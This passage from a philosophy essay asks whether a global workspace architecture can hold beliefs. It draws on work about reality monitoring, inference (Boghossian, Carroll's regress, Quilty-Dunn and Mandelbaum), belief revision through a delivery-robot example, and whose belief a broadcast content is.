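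The case is imaginary, so it is not evidence of how brains form beliefs. But if it is coherent, believing something about one's surroundings does not require perceptual experience or a mark from the discriminator. There is a stronger case for requiring some estimate of reliability. If the thought of an X came to the superblindsighter with no indication of whether to trust it, that thought would be hard to distinguish from the patient's guess or an idle fancy.

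### Where the indicator list puts belief

*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* reprints a list of indicators of consciousness by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. Belief appears in the list only under higher-order theories, a group that includes Lau's theory. One indicator in this group is monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another, the one in which belief appears, also requires "a strong disposition to update beliefs" in line with the results of monitoring.

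In Lau's theory, a discriminator marks some signals as real, but the mark has no effect unless some system relies on the signals that have it. The theory therefore has to assume a belief-forming system that receives the discriminator's output. It explains which perceptions influence that system, but not what makes the system's states beliefs.

The theories are less sharply divided than the list suggests. Defenders of Lau's theory want a system in which any belief can in principle bear on any other, and broadcasting contents to many processes is one way to achieve this. A workspace could supply the connections, while reality monitoring determined which perceptual contents the system should rely on.

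Researchers have begun to look for the belief indicator in language models, and their method shows how easily an account of belief can leave out truth. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define a belief as an internal representation that emerges in response to an input and guides the model's answer, and they say explicitly that the model need not hold it to be true. In one test, they asked models questions such as what the capital of France is, after adding a false claim that it is New York. They then measured how often they could decode each answer from the model's internal states as it reasoned.

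With no false claim in the prompt, the median score for Gemma, one of Google's models, was 0.45 on a scale from 1 (only the correct answer) to −1 (only the false one). The score fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when it attributed the claim to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This difference looks like sensitivity to how reliable a source is, but the score was lowest, at −0.49, when the researchers told the model to treat the user's statements as absolutely authoritative. A person who followed that instruction would answer "New York" without believing it, as a lawyer can accept her client's innocence for the purposes of a trial. The measure shows which answer dominates the model's processing, but not whether the model accepts that answer as true or is only following an instruction.

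### Beliefs as probabilities

The word "belief" has another meaning in models that treat the brain as a predictor of its own sensory input. Whyte and Smith (2020), in *The Predictive Global Neuronal Workspace*, describe conscious access as "belief updating". These beliefs are probability distributions, which the brain updates approximately according to Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a walker's brain starts with a probability of 1 in 100 that there is a snake on the path ahead. She then glimpses a coiled shape that is 50 times as likely to appear if there is a snake as if there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is about 34 per cent. That may be enough to make her stop, but it would be odd to say she believes there is a snake, because she doesn't know yet and is about to look again.

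In Whyte and Smith's model, lower levels infer what is present from moment to moment, and higher levels deal with longer stretches of time and more abstract matters. Ignition occurs when a higher level draws on the lower ones to support something that extends over time, such as the report "I see a red square". The model reproduces several experimental findings, including some that were hard to explain with the original theory.

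A study of monkeys gives some reason to connect ignition with taking something to be the case. The monkeys had learned to move their eyes to a certain place if they saw a very faint spot. When they saw it, there was strong activity in the prefrontal cortex, and when they missed it, the signal faded before it got there. When a monkey responded as if it had seen a spot but there was none, the prefrontal cortex also showed an ignition-like burst, though a weaker one. Ignition therefore followed what the monkey apparently took to be there rather than what was there. However, the monkeys were also deciding where to look, and the activity may partly reflect that decision. The spontaneous ignitions that Dehaene describes in daydreams also suggest that ignition can happen without anyone taking the content to be true.

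The probabilities in such a model differ from a person's beliefs in at least two ways. First, every level of the model has them, so the early visual system has "beliefs" about edges and motion that the person knows nothing about. Second, they can contradict what she believes. When she looks at the Müller-Lyer lines, her visual system still treats unequal lengths as more probable, even when she is certain they are equal.

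The models also use probability to represent what an organism needs. Whyte and Smith's framework, active inference, starts from the fact that living things must stay within certain limits, such as a body temperature of about 36.5 to 37.5 degrees, and treats readings outside those limits as surprising. An organism then acts to bring about the observations it prefers. On this description, a woman with a temperature of 39 degrees who takes a tablet is acting to make her sensations match her internal model's predictions. But she took the tablet because she doesn't believe that her temperature is normal.

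A person's beliefs may still have something to do with probabilities. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be confident enough of it. On that view, the probabilities at the highest level of Whyte and Smith's model could be a person's degrees of belief, because they control what she reports and plans. We would also need to know whether they respond to the rest of what she knows. We can't learn this from the mathematics, which applies equally well to an edge detector.

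### Whether a tag is only more information

Someone who thinks that the workspace only routes information could accept everything so far and say that a confidence estimate is just more information to route. The delivery robot's message might read "The bridge is closed, 90 per cent reliable". If the robot's programs have fixed responses to any mention of the bridge, the reliability estimate will not affect where the robot goes.

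Worse, a person can entertain the tag without believing it. A reader of a detective novel can have in mind that the butler did it and that the evidence against him is overwhelming, without believing either. If a content becomes a belief only when the system takes its tag to be true, the tag would presumably need a further tag, and so on without end.

The best reply is that a tag changes how the system uses a content without being another content the system has to accept, which stops the regress. In the example of the bird in the hedge, the variances of 1 and 4 determine how much each estimate of the bird's position counts. The calculation gives the sound less weight because its variance is higher, and the system does not also have to believe that hearing has a variance of 4.

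Shea and Frith's own view is slightly more complicated, because they think that confidence is itself available throughout the workspace, which is why people can report it. Confidence then has two roles, being reported and determining how much each piece of information counts, and it can play the first without the second. Suppose a cook says that she trusts her new kitchen scales much more than the old ones, and then takes the plain average of their readings. She has correctly reported how reliable each is, but her confidence has had no effect on her estimate, and only the second role bears on which reading she takes to be right.

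This difference can be tested. Shea and Frith suggest training people to produce the pattern of brain activity that goes with low confidence, then asking them to produce it just before the second of two stimuli they have to compare. If the second stimulus then counted for less in their decision, this would be evidence that the tag affects how information is used. They also predict that people who are busy with another task will give too much weight to information they have little confidence in.

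The reply is limited because suppositions affect use too. The couple planning for a higher rent draw conclusions from it, and a tag that only gave a content more weight within an exercise like theirs would not make it a belief. For the walker to believe the snake is real, the mark must affect what she does outside any such exercise, such as whether she steps back and warns the person behind her. On Lau's theory, it does so in ordinary cases, because she is strongly disposed to believe what she sees. But if she knows that a local artist leaves rubber snakes on the path, she may resist that disposition even though the mark is just as strong.

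## Reasoning from workspace contents and revising them

A walker who thinks there is a snake on the path may conclude that she should put her dog on its lead. If she then sees that the snake is made of rubber, she will normally drop the idea. An inferential agent can take both steps. But a router could carry the same contents in the same order, so the order of contents in a workspace does not show whether the system is reasoning with them.

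### Inference and mere causation

Boghossian (2012) starts *What is inference?* with someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. This person knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and so concludes that they are wet and chooses shoes accordingly.

He must do more than have these thoughts one after another, since unrelated thoughts also follow one another. It is also not enough for the earlier thoughts to cause the later one. In an example Boghossian takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees a woman called Aline, drops his coffee as a result, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. Seeing Aline helped cause this belief, but he did not infer it from seeing her.

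The problem here might be that the causation is indirect, running through the coffee. Boghossian therefore adds the example of a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second but is not his reason for it.

Boghossian explains this by saying that the depressive does not take the first thought to support the second. Under his taking condition, adapted from Gottlob Frege, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. The premises need not really support it, since people often reason badly.

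The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. An ordinary person couldn't infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic without going through the proof, even though it follows from them, because they couldn't see that the axioms support it. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), Boghossian also argues that we hold people responsible for how they reason but not for what their thoughts remind them of. He thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something people do.

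Inferring from a content does not require believing it. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian, points out that people also infer from suppositions, and from claims they think are false and are trying to refute. Boghossian agrees and says that his account extends to such cases. An experiment by Handley and colleagues, reported in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions*, suggests that people follow arguments to conclusions they do not believe, even without trying. Participants read short arguments, some with absurd conclusions such as that a feather is heavy. They were quicker and more accurate at judging whether a conclusion followed than whether it was believable. When the two answers conflicted, the logic interfered with judgements of believability, but believability hardly affected judgements of logic.

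### Achilles' notebook

The taking condition runs into a problem that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal. The tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles gets it to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. He writes this in his notebook, and the tortoise asks again why it must accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on. When the narrator returns months later, the notebook contains more than a thousand premises and the tortoise still has not drawn the conclusion.

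If taking the premises to support the conclusion meant believing that they do, and that belief were itself one of the premises, nobody could ever finish an inference. A workspace would not help, because broadcasting "these premises support that conclusion" would only give the system another content to reason from.

Boghossian considers letting the extra belief work in the background instead of as a premise. But a background belief differs from a premise only in that the thinker does not base the conclusion on it. The proposal therefore relies on the idea of basing a conclusion on something, which is what Boghossian set out to explain. Such beliefs may also be too sophisticated for some people who can clearly reason. A child playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks his friend would not have left it there if hiding behind that tree, and looks behind the hedge.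 The child may have no concept of a premise or of one claim supporting another.

Boghossian's preferred answer is that people infer by following rules, such as modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". But this threatens a second regress. Someone who follows the rule of answering every email at once has to know the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that she must answer it. If following a rule always takes an inference, and every inference consists in following a rule, then each inference requires another, without end. Boghossian considers an unconscious mechanism that applies the rule for her, but he thinks this would make the inference something that happens inside her instead of something she does. He ends up treating rule-following as a basic notion that we cannot analyse further.

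That is a serious drawback, because it leaves us with no way to tell whether a given system is inferring. If the only options were a mysterious ability and an endless notebook, the inferential view of the workspace would be hard to defend.

### Inference with less in it

Carroll's story also suggests a way out, because Achilles' mistake is to write the rule down. A system can conform to a rule because of how it works, without containing a statement of the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum build their account of inference on this idea. They call a rule "built into the architecture" of a mind if, whenever the mind has representations that fit the first part of the rule, it produces one that fits the second part, unless something interferes. On their account, a step from one representation to another is an inference if both have sentence-like parts and the mind takes the step because the arrangement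 of these parts fits a built-in rule of logic.

A system that always went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not qualify, because its rule applies only to rain and streets, while modus ponens applies to any subject. The delivery robot's fixed responses to any message about the bridge fail for the same reason.

They also give a practical way to distinguish inference from association. Suppose a woman has always inferred that a fruit is yellow from its being a banana, and then learns that bananas are really red and that she has been pranked. She will stop making the inference. But if she merely associates the thought of Donald Trump with the thought that the sun will one day explode, learning that the two are unrelated will not stop the one from prompting the other. To weaken the association, she needs to experience one without the other repeatedly. Similarly, if the depressive's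 gloomy thought persists despite every argument that his own fun has nothing to do with suffering elsewhere, he was probably not inferring it.

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, requires even less for inference. A customer queuing at the post office listens to the clerk and is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, expression and way of handling the parcels, but could not say so if asked. Siegel still counts this as an inference, because the conclusion is only as good as the observations behind it. A further belief that *something* about the clerk shows kindness would not help explain the inference, since the particular tone and expressions led the customer to the conclusion. For Siegel, inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, and the thinker can recognise that the information supports the conclusion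 simply by responding to it.

Boghossian would describe the post office differently. In a similar case from Mark Richard, it suddenly strikes a man that two acquaintances are sleeping together. Boghossian says that the man has an intuition and infers nothing. Richard thinks that a person can be responsible for her unconscious reasoning as a vice-president is responsible for what happens on the assembly line. Boghossian replies that this makes her responsible for the resulting belief, which she can check, but not for the process that led to it.

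Boghossian may be right about responsibility but wrong to make it part of inference. The child playing hide-and-seek reaches his conclusion because of what he saw, and would give it up if he learned that the bicycle belonged to someone else. We need to find this dependence in a workspace system. The leaner accounts, Siegel's and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, describe it without a regress, but neither is complete. Siegel does not analyse the special kind of response she has in mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rule out inferences between images by definition, which would be a serious restriction if Carruthers is right that the workspace holds mainly sensory contents.

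### Where the inference happens

In a workspace system, inference could take place in the workspace, in a consumer system, or over a series of broadcasts. An account that puts it in the wrong place may tacitly assume a small inner reasoner that does all the inferring.

Shanahan (2005), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and warns against thinking of it as a unit that stores or processes information. On this picture, the workspace cannot itself combine "it rained" with "if it rained, the streets are wet". Only a consumer system that receives both contents could do that.

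Suppose, then, that one consumer system does the reasoning, taking in the premises and returning the conclusion. If it had to understand the premises and judge whether they were good evidence, we would have explained the walker's reasoning by putting another reasoner inside her. It could instead apply modus ponens because of the way it is built, as a pocket calculator adds without understanding numbers. This avoids the inner reasoner but does not show that the whole system has drawn the conclusion. If the result never left the reasoning system, it would not affect the walker's speech or planning.

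The third option is that inference takes place over a series of broadcasts. Shanahan's simulated robot shows how this might work. It stands among three coloured cylinders, and its camera shows only the one in front. Its reflexes favour turning right, but another mechanism holds the movement back while the robot simulates the result. The simulation produces an image of a red cylinder, which the robot has learned to avoid, so the tendency to turn right weakens and turning left takes its place. The robot then simulates turning left, gets an image of a blue cylinder, which it prefers, and turns left. One component produces the image, another reacts to it, and the workspace carries the results between them, without any component evaluating the whole plan.

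This robot probably doesn't infer anything, because it relies on learned associations between images. If someone told it that the red cylinder had been repainted, it could not use the information. A series of broadcasts can also be a train of thought that involves no inference, like the depressive's. The best answer therefore combines the second and third options. Consumer systems take the individual steps, and the workspace makes each result available to all the other systems. The series is an inference when each step depends on the earlier contents in the right way, and would have come out differently if those contents had been relevantly different.

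Boghossian would object that this leaves out the thinker, since he denies that "sub-personal bits of us" reason. But a person can do something by means of parts that do not do it themselves. For example, a person digests a meal, although no single stomach cell does.

### Whether reasoning needs the workspace

According to workspace theorists, a single step can run unconsciously, but using its result in the next step requires the workspace. Sackur and Dehaene tested this in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). In a task of this kind, people see a digit, add 2, and say whether the result is larger or smaller than 5. If the digit is 4, the right answer is "larger", because 4 + 2 = 6, but a person who compared the original digit with 5 would say "smaller".

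Sackur and Dehaene found that people do start to make this mistake. At first, they compare the digit on the screen instead of the sum, so two steps that should happen in order partly overlap. People could do each step without consciously seeing the digit, but they could not chain the two. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) compared pairs of independent quick tasks with pairs in which the second task used the result of the first. Chaining made people slower and their response times more variable, beyond the usual effect of doing two tasks in a row.

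These results count against a sharp distinction between routing and reasoning. Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill explain in *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* that the brain needs flexible routing to make the output of one operation the input of another. A system with many specialised parts needs routing in order to reason, although routing alone may not amount to reasoning.

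The best-known evidence that chaining operations does not require awareness comes from a 2012 study by Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues. They hid problems such as 9 − 3 − 4 by showing them to one eye while showing bright, rapidly changing patterns to the other. Participants then read a visible number aloud slightly faster if it was the answer to the hidden problem. This happened with subtraction but not with addition. If participants really worked out the answers, they chained two operations without awareness.

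Later analyses have weakened this claim a good deal. In 2018, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data, allowing for differences among the numbers as well as among the people who read them. They found only weak evidence that the hidden sums had any effect, and the supposed difference between subtraction and addition disappeared when they tested it directly. David Shanks had also pointed out that the original researchers excluded people who seemed to have seen the sums, but because tests of awareness are imperfect, some of those who remained had probably seen them too. Moors and Hesselmann called the evidence inconclusive, and it is too weak to overturn the findings on chaining.

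The evidence is better for unconscious reasoning in a single step. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a study in which Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between two masks. People then processed q more easily, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. This looks like modus ponens, since mere association would have worked in both directions. However, everyone saw the conditional consciously, and processing q more easily does not show that anyone came to believe q.

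Weighing evidence can differ from reasoning in steps, because it can consist of just adding up many small items. In *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues (2011) showed people a series of arrows and asked which way they pointed overall. Masks made the arrows easy to see in some trials and hard to see in others. People could accumulate the evidence in both conditions, but they used it differently. In corrected figures that de Lange and colleagues published in 2013, later arrows had a steadily greater influence on the decision when the arrows were easy to see (p = 0.002). The trend was not significant when they were hard to see (p = 0.19), and the difference between the conditions was significant (p = 0.011). This suggests that awareness gives people more control over how they use evidence, but the hard-to-see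 arrows were not invisible, so the study cannot show what people do without any awareness.

Dehaene holds that virtually any chain of processes can run unconsciously once practice has made it automatic. Suppose someone absorbed in a book does not consciously notice her front door open and shut, but a moment later finds herself believing that her flatmate is home. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version, she usually hears her landlord at the door but knows he is abroad, so association alone would have led her to think of him instead. If this is an inference, she reached a new belief without first broadcasting her evidence, so the workspace is probably not necessary for all inference. It seems to matter most when a person has to combine steps she has never combined before, which is also when inferential integration is hardest to achieve without it.

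### Keeping the reasons

Workspace contents last only seconds, so a conclusion becomes a standing belief only if broadcasting it changes what is in memory. It also matters whether the system can later undo that change.

Boghossian thinks that when someone makes a judgement, it goes into memory together with its basis, and the resulting belief keeps that basis unless she reconsiders it. He argues for this using the example of long proofs. A mathematician cannot hold all the steps in mind at once, but her belief in the theorem still rests on those steps rather than on her memory of having gone through them, even if she has since forgotten how the proof went.

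This may be right about what justifies a belief, but a system can't use a forgotten basis to revise one. If a mathematician finds an error in a lemma and no longer remembers that her theorem depended on it, she will go on believing the theorem. A system can give up a conclusion when its support fails only if it keeps a usable record of what the conclusion depended on or can work the conclusion out again. The links between hypotheses on the Hearsay blackboard were such a record.

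Logic alone cannot determine how a thinker should revise her beliefs. She can use built-in rules such as modus ponens to work out what follows from her beliefs, but when a conclusion contradicts something she already believes, the rules don't determine which belief to give up. A belief can also lose its support without any contradiction.

### Taking the ferry

Two robots must each deliver a parcel to someone on an island, which they can reach by bridge in ten minutes or by ferry in an hour. Their workspaces are identical, and both read a notice saying that the bridge is closed. The first robot is a router whose planning program posts "take the ferry" whenever it receives "the bridge is closed". The second is an inferential agent. Its planning program combines the closure with stored information about routes, and its memory program records what each conclusion depends on. On the way to the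 ferry, both robots see the date in their photograph of the notice and realise that the notice is a year old.

| Content broadcast | The router | The inferential agent |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is closed" | Stores the message | Stores the message and records that it came from the notice |
| "Take the ferry" | Heads for the ferry and tells the customer to expect a delay | Does the same, and records that the plan depends on the bridge being closed |
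| "The notice is a year old" | Stores this as another fact | Stops relying on the notice, so it no longer treats the closure as settled |
| Next broadcast | "The ferry leaves at noon" | "Is the bridge open?" |
| Result | Takes the ferry and still reports that the bridge is closed | Checks the bridge, then keeps or changes its plan and updates the customer |

Up to the third broadcast, the robots behave the same way, and nobody could tell them apart by reading their workspaces. Afterwards, the router's memory contains "the bridge is closed" and "the notice is a year old". These statements are consistent, so a program that only checked for contradictions would find nothing wrong.

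The inferential agent has lost its reason for thinking that the bridge is closed, but it does not conclude that the bridge is open, because an old notice is not evidence of that. If it had also heard about the closure on the radio that morning, it should keep its plan. Either way, it should keep the other things it learned, such as that the ferry takes an hour and that the notice exists.

An engineer could give the router a new rule, so that "the notice is a year old" cancels the ferry. This would work in that case, but the robot might instead learn that the notice was about a different bridge, or that a prankster had put it up, and each case would need another rule. A cruder rule that cancelled the ferry after any news about the notice would also cancel it if the robot learned that the notice was printed on yellow paper. The inferential agent can handle all of these cases with the same record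 if it can tell which facts bear on whether to trust a notice. The workspace itself does not supply that ability, which may take a great deal of general knowledge.

The example also helps to distinguish belief from other attitudes that support inference. A couple who only suppose that their rent will rise can draw conclusions from this and correct those conclusions, for instance when they find a cheaper removal van. But they can keep supposing it after hearing that their landlord has no plans to raise the rent, because the supposition never depended on evidence. Similarly, Cohen's lawyer may go on using "my client is innocent" as a premise in court after seeing evidence of the client's guilt. Someone who believed either of these things would have to reconsider it in light of the evidence. A state from which the system can draw conclusions is therefore more like a belief if the state itself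 is also open to revision by evidence.

### People who miss the evidence

People often do no better than the router. Siegel describes someone who knows that a café is closed on Mondays but still plans to have lunch there on Monday. She leaves this information out of her planning, rather than weighing it and dismissing it. Siegel also discusses a virtual-reality experiment in which people had to pick tall yellow blocks off a conveyor belt and put them to one side. Sometimes a block shrank after they had picked it up, and many people still put it with the tall ones, even though they were looking straight at it.

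People can also partly keep a conclusion after learning, as the robots did, that their evidence for it was worthless. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. The researchers then explained that the scores had nothing to do with how people had done. Those who had received high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than those who had received low scores rated theirs.

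Other failures occur when someone reasons validly from premises they would have done better to question. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a student, Marcus, who has gone through humiliating rituals to join a fraternity. He believes that he is not stupid, and that only a stupid person would go through this for a mediocre club, so he unconsciously revises his opinion of the club and concludes that it is excellent.

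If believers had to draw every conclusion, or give up every belief whose support had failed, nobody would have any beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for lapses by treating them as failures of performance. On their account, a mind can have a rule built into it even if the rule describes only a small share of what the mind does, because distraction or a lack of memory can interfere. This is too generous on its own, since one could excuse any router by saying that something always interferes.

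If a friend ends the interference by saying "But it's Monday", the woman who was going to the café will usually change her plan at once and stop looking forward to its soup. She does not need a new rule for cafés to do this. Some beliefs resist even such reminders, as the fake scores show, but the people who held them could revise many others. When the router is given a reminder that the notice is a year old, it broadcasts the message again and still chooses the ferry.

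## Which system the belief belongs to

In an experiment by the psychologists Lackner and Garrett, people heard a different voice in each ear and attended to only one. The attended voice said sentences such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack", which could mean that he extinguished the lantern or set it outside. For some listeners, the other voice said "He extinguished the lantern". Dennett reports in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* that these listeners could not say what they had heard in the unattended ear, but they favoured the interpretation of the attended sentence that matched it.

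Something in each listener understood the second sentence and used it as evidence about the first, yet the listener had no belief about what the second voice had said. A content can therefore function partly as a belief does inside a person without being that person's belief. The same could happen in a workspace. Even if some part of a system takes a content to be true, reasons from it and would give it up if the evidence changed, the belief might belong to that part rather than to the whole system, or to no one.

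### People and their parts

Dennett drew the distinction behind this in 1969, when he separated explanations of what people do and feel from explanations at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". "She jumped because she thought there was a snake" is a personal explanation. A subpersonal one might mention a visual area that classified a shape as a snake and a motor area that responded. Psychologists often describe subpersonal parts in words they also use for people, such as when they say that a "central executive" in working memory discriminates between relevant and irrelevant information.

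Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, says that Dennett found the distinction already implicit in Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought philosophers tend to misunderstand questions about persons. Some philosophers, including Hornsby, treat personal explanations as independent of what we learn about a person's parts. On that view, no fact about broadcasting could make a content the walker's belief, though such facts might explain how she can have beliefs at all.

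Dennett later tried to explain the person in terms of the parts. He says that one routine in a computer program has computational access to another if it can use the other's results. Parts of the brain have this kind of access to each other, often when the person does not. For example, some stages of vision must use signals about eye movements and from the inner ear that people are unaware of. The ability to report a content does not identify the person either. Dennett compares the brain's speech system to Ron Nessen, President Ford's press secretary, who could tell the public only what reached him, while Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was acting on a great deal that Nessen did not know.

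The Ford administration had departments, executives and a spokesman, and such an organisation can act almost like one person, but Dennett thinks it was obviously not like anything to *be* the Ford administration. Broadcast is a relation among parts, so a theory that only specified which parts receive a content could be equally true of a government, and we would still not know what makes the content available to someone.

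### A body in one place

Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, accepts global workspace theory but denies that a workspace is enough to make a conscious subject. He thinks that the rest comes from having a body. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An animal's body is a single connected thing, which cannot move in two directions at once.
2. The animal carries its senses with it, so they all take in the world from the same place.
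3. Its specialised processes all serve that body. Their job is to keep it safe and well, and they can do this only by moving its muscles.
4. The contents of the workspace therefore concern how things stand from where this body is, and for this body.

Shanahan calls this a "cascade of unities". He concludes that a workspace in such a body has a point of view and that the result is a subject.

The body matters because any workspace needs messages that all the recipients can understand and a common standard for choosing which message to broadcast. Shanahan asks readers to imagine a village radio station where people phone in with news of fêtes and traffic accidents, and the station decides what to broadcast. A caller cannot say "this car" or "over there", because the listeners are not with her, so she has to say something like "the bypass east of Aylsham". Processes in one brain are more like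 the parts of a shower's temperature control, where a "too hot" signal does not have to specify which water it concerns. When someone notices a cat walking into the room, all her brain processes can exchange messages about it without first having to specify which cat they concern.

This is a plausible account of how an animal's workspace comes to have a point of view, but Shanahan concedes that a scattered system might make its messages intelligible with names and descriptions, as the callers do. A common purpose can also come from something other than a body, such as a job. The weakest step is the last one, from a point of view to a subject. Shanahan supports it by appealing to the attitude people take towards such a creature, echoing Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another person is "an attitude towards a soul". Few people would take that attitude towards the delivery robot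 with five programs, which mistook questions for answers, even though it had one body, one camera and one job.

Having a viewpoint also differs from owning a belief. In *The Projective Consciousness Model*, Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023) complain that workspace theorists have set the subjective perspective aside, and they propose a workspace organised around one. Its contents form a three-dimensional space seen from a point, which the system can move using the geometry of perspective, for example to work out what someone else can see. Suppose a woman at dinner imagines the table from her friend's seat opposite. The salt on her right appears on the left in her image. Any belief she forms from the image is still her own, even though the image has her friend's viewpoint.

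Shanahan could answer that she is only borrowing a viewpoint. He makes a similar point about people who see through distant cameras, which they can do only because they already have a viewpoint centred on their own bodies. But then the belief seems to be hers because it guides her hand to the salt, not because of the viewpoint in the image.

### The systems that make up the agent

Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, suggests a different answer almost in passing, while discussing what makes an achievement good for the person who achieves it. Gwen Bradford thinks that consciousness connects the achievement to the person by bringing it into their experience. Levy replies that access consciousness could connect them just as well, because it makes information available to "the processing systems constitutive of the agent". He adds that his thoughts about giraffes are private, since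 only he receives the broadcast.

Levy does not apply this to belief, but one easily could. An agent consists of certain systems, such as those for planning, memory and speech. Broadcasting a content makes it available to these systems, and so to the agent. If they then treat the content as true and reason from it, the agent believes it. The walker's belief about the snake would be her own because the consumer systems that use it make her up, and the content would not have to reach any further inner audience.

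*Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso 2015) describes an earlier book in which Levy argues that only a conscious content can interact with the full range of a person's attitudes. One of the book's cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who one night in 1987 drove 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law, strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He said he had been sleepwalking, and the court acquitted him. Parks must have processed information about the road to drive there. But Levy argues that if Parks was asleep, the fact that he was stabbing an innocent person who was begging him to stop never interacted with his beliefs and values, so the attack did not express them.

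In a gentler case, a woman who had taken a sleeping pill got up, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She remembered nothing afterwards. Levy explains such behaviour by "action scripts", well-practised chains of movements that run to the end once triggered and respond to only a narrow range of cues. If he is right, the woman's sleeping brain contained what it needed to write the invitations, but she did not believe she was having people to dinner.

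Levy extends the argument to people who are awake. Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated, and people gave more weight to whichever quality the man had. The participants were conscious of the reason they gave but not of the preference behind it, so Levy denies that the preference expressed who they were as agents. Schwitzgebel would probably object, since he thinks Juliet's automatic reactions to her students count towards what she believes.

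It is difficult for Levy to say which systems constitute the agent. The process that interpreted the sentence about the lantern was in the listener's head and helped her understand speech. If it is not one of the systems that constitute her, we need to know why. Answering that she has no access to its contents would not help, because the account was supposed to explain what it is for *her* to have access.

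### The self as a background

Baars places the self in the contexts that surround the workspace. In his theory, a context is an unconscious structure, such as a set of goals or expectations, that shapes what becomes conscious. Contexts form a hierarchy. A passing aim like catching a bus would be near the bottom, and a lifelong concern like being a good parent near the top. Baars identifies the self with the higher and more lasting levels of whichever hierarchy is dominant. These levels provide continuity as the contents of the workspace change.

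Baars bases this on a comparison between experiences that people spontaneously attribute to themselves and experiences that feel alien to them. In his account of slips of the tongue, a man is furious with a friend but cannot bring himself to express it. When the friend suggests lunch, the man means to say "I'd like to meet you very badly", but says "I'd like to beat you very madly". Baars suggests that an angry goal entered the workspace long enough to trigger the words, but too briefly for the man's other goals to suppress it. The man sincerely denies that he meant them. On this account, a content can be broadcast without the man recognising it as his own, because it conflicts with the goals that normally govern what he does.

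Kihlstrom (2022), in *Consciousness, the Unconscious, and the Self*, holds that the connection must be more explicit, with a conscious state linked in working memory to a representation of the self as the one acting or experiencing. But that representation would be one more content, and a confused system could link it to the wrong thing. Baars's context avoids this problem because it works by influencing which contents reach the workspace and what happens to them. Baars distinguishes this context from the self-concept, the picture of themselves that people build through self-monitoring.

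Baars's comparison is good evidence about what people *feel* is theirs, but this can differ from what they believe. A woman who learns at fifty that she was adopted may believe it even though it feels alien to her sense of who she is. The angry man may really want to hit his friend, whatever he says. Many things without a self also have a stable background. A newspaper's policies, for example, can outlast its editors and shape what goes on its front page.

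### How many believers there are

For a healthy walker, it makes little difference which of these answers is right, because the same person has the body, the systems and the background. The answers differ in four less ordinary cases.

- **A split-brain patient.** Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the patient's hemispheres to control epilepsy. In well-known experiments by Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others, such patients often said they had seen nothing when a word appeared only to the right hemisphere, but could pick out the object it named with the left hand. Researchers dispute how divided these patients' minds are. Suppose that this one has a workspace in each hemisphere.
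- **A committee.** Its members share a notice board, where they post information for one another.
- **Two robots.** They deliver parcels in different parts of town and share a single workspace by radio.
- **A reasoner without a body.** A program with no sensors or limbs checks a company's accounts, draws conclusions and revises them when it finds errors.

| Case | A body in one place | The agent's own systems | A stable background |
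|---|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patient | Two, if each workspace guides the body | Two, if each hemisphere has enough systems to make an agent | One, if the hemispheres still share a background |
| Committee | Only the members | The members, and also the committee if it is an agent | The members, and also the committee if its aims and rules last |
| Two robots | None, unless each also has a workspace of its own | One or two, depending on whether they are one agent | One, if a single background governs the shared workspace |
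| Reasoner without a body | None | One, if its systems make up an agent | One, while its background lasts |

Shanahan's argument is about conscious subjects, so the entries for a body count believers only if every believer has to be one.

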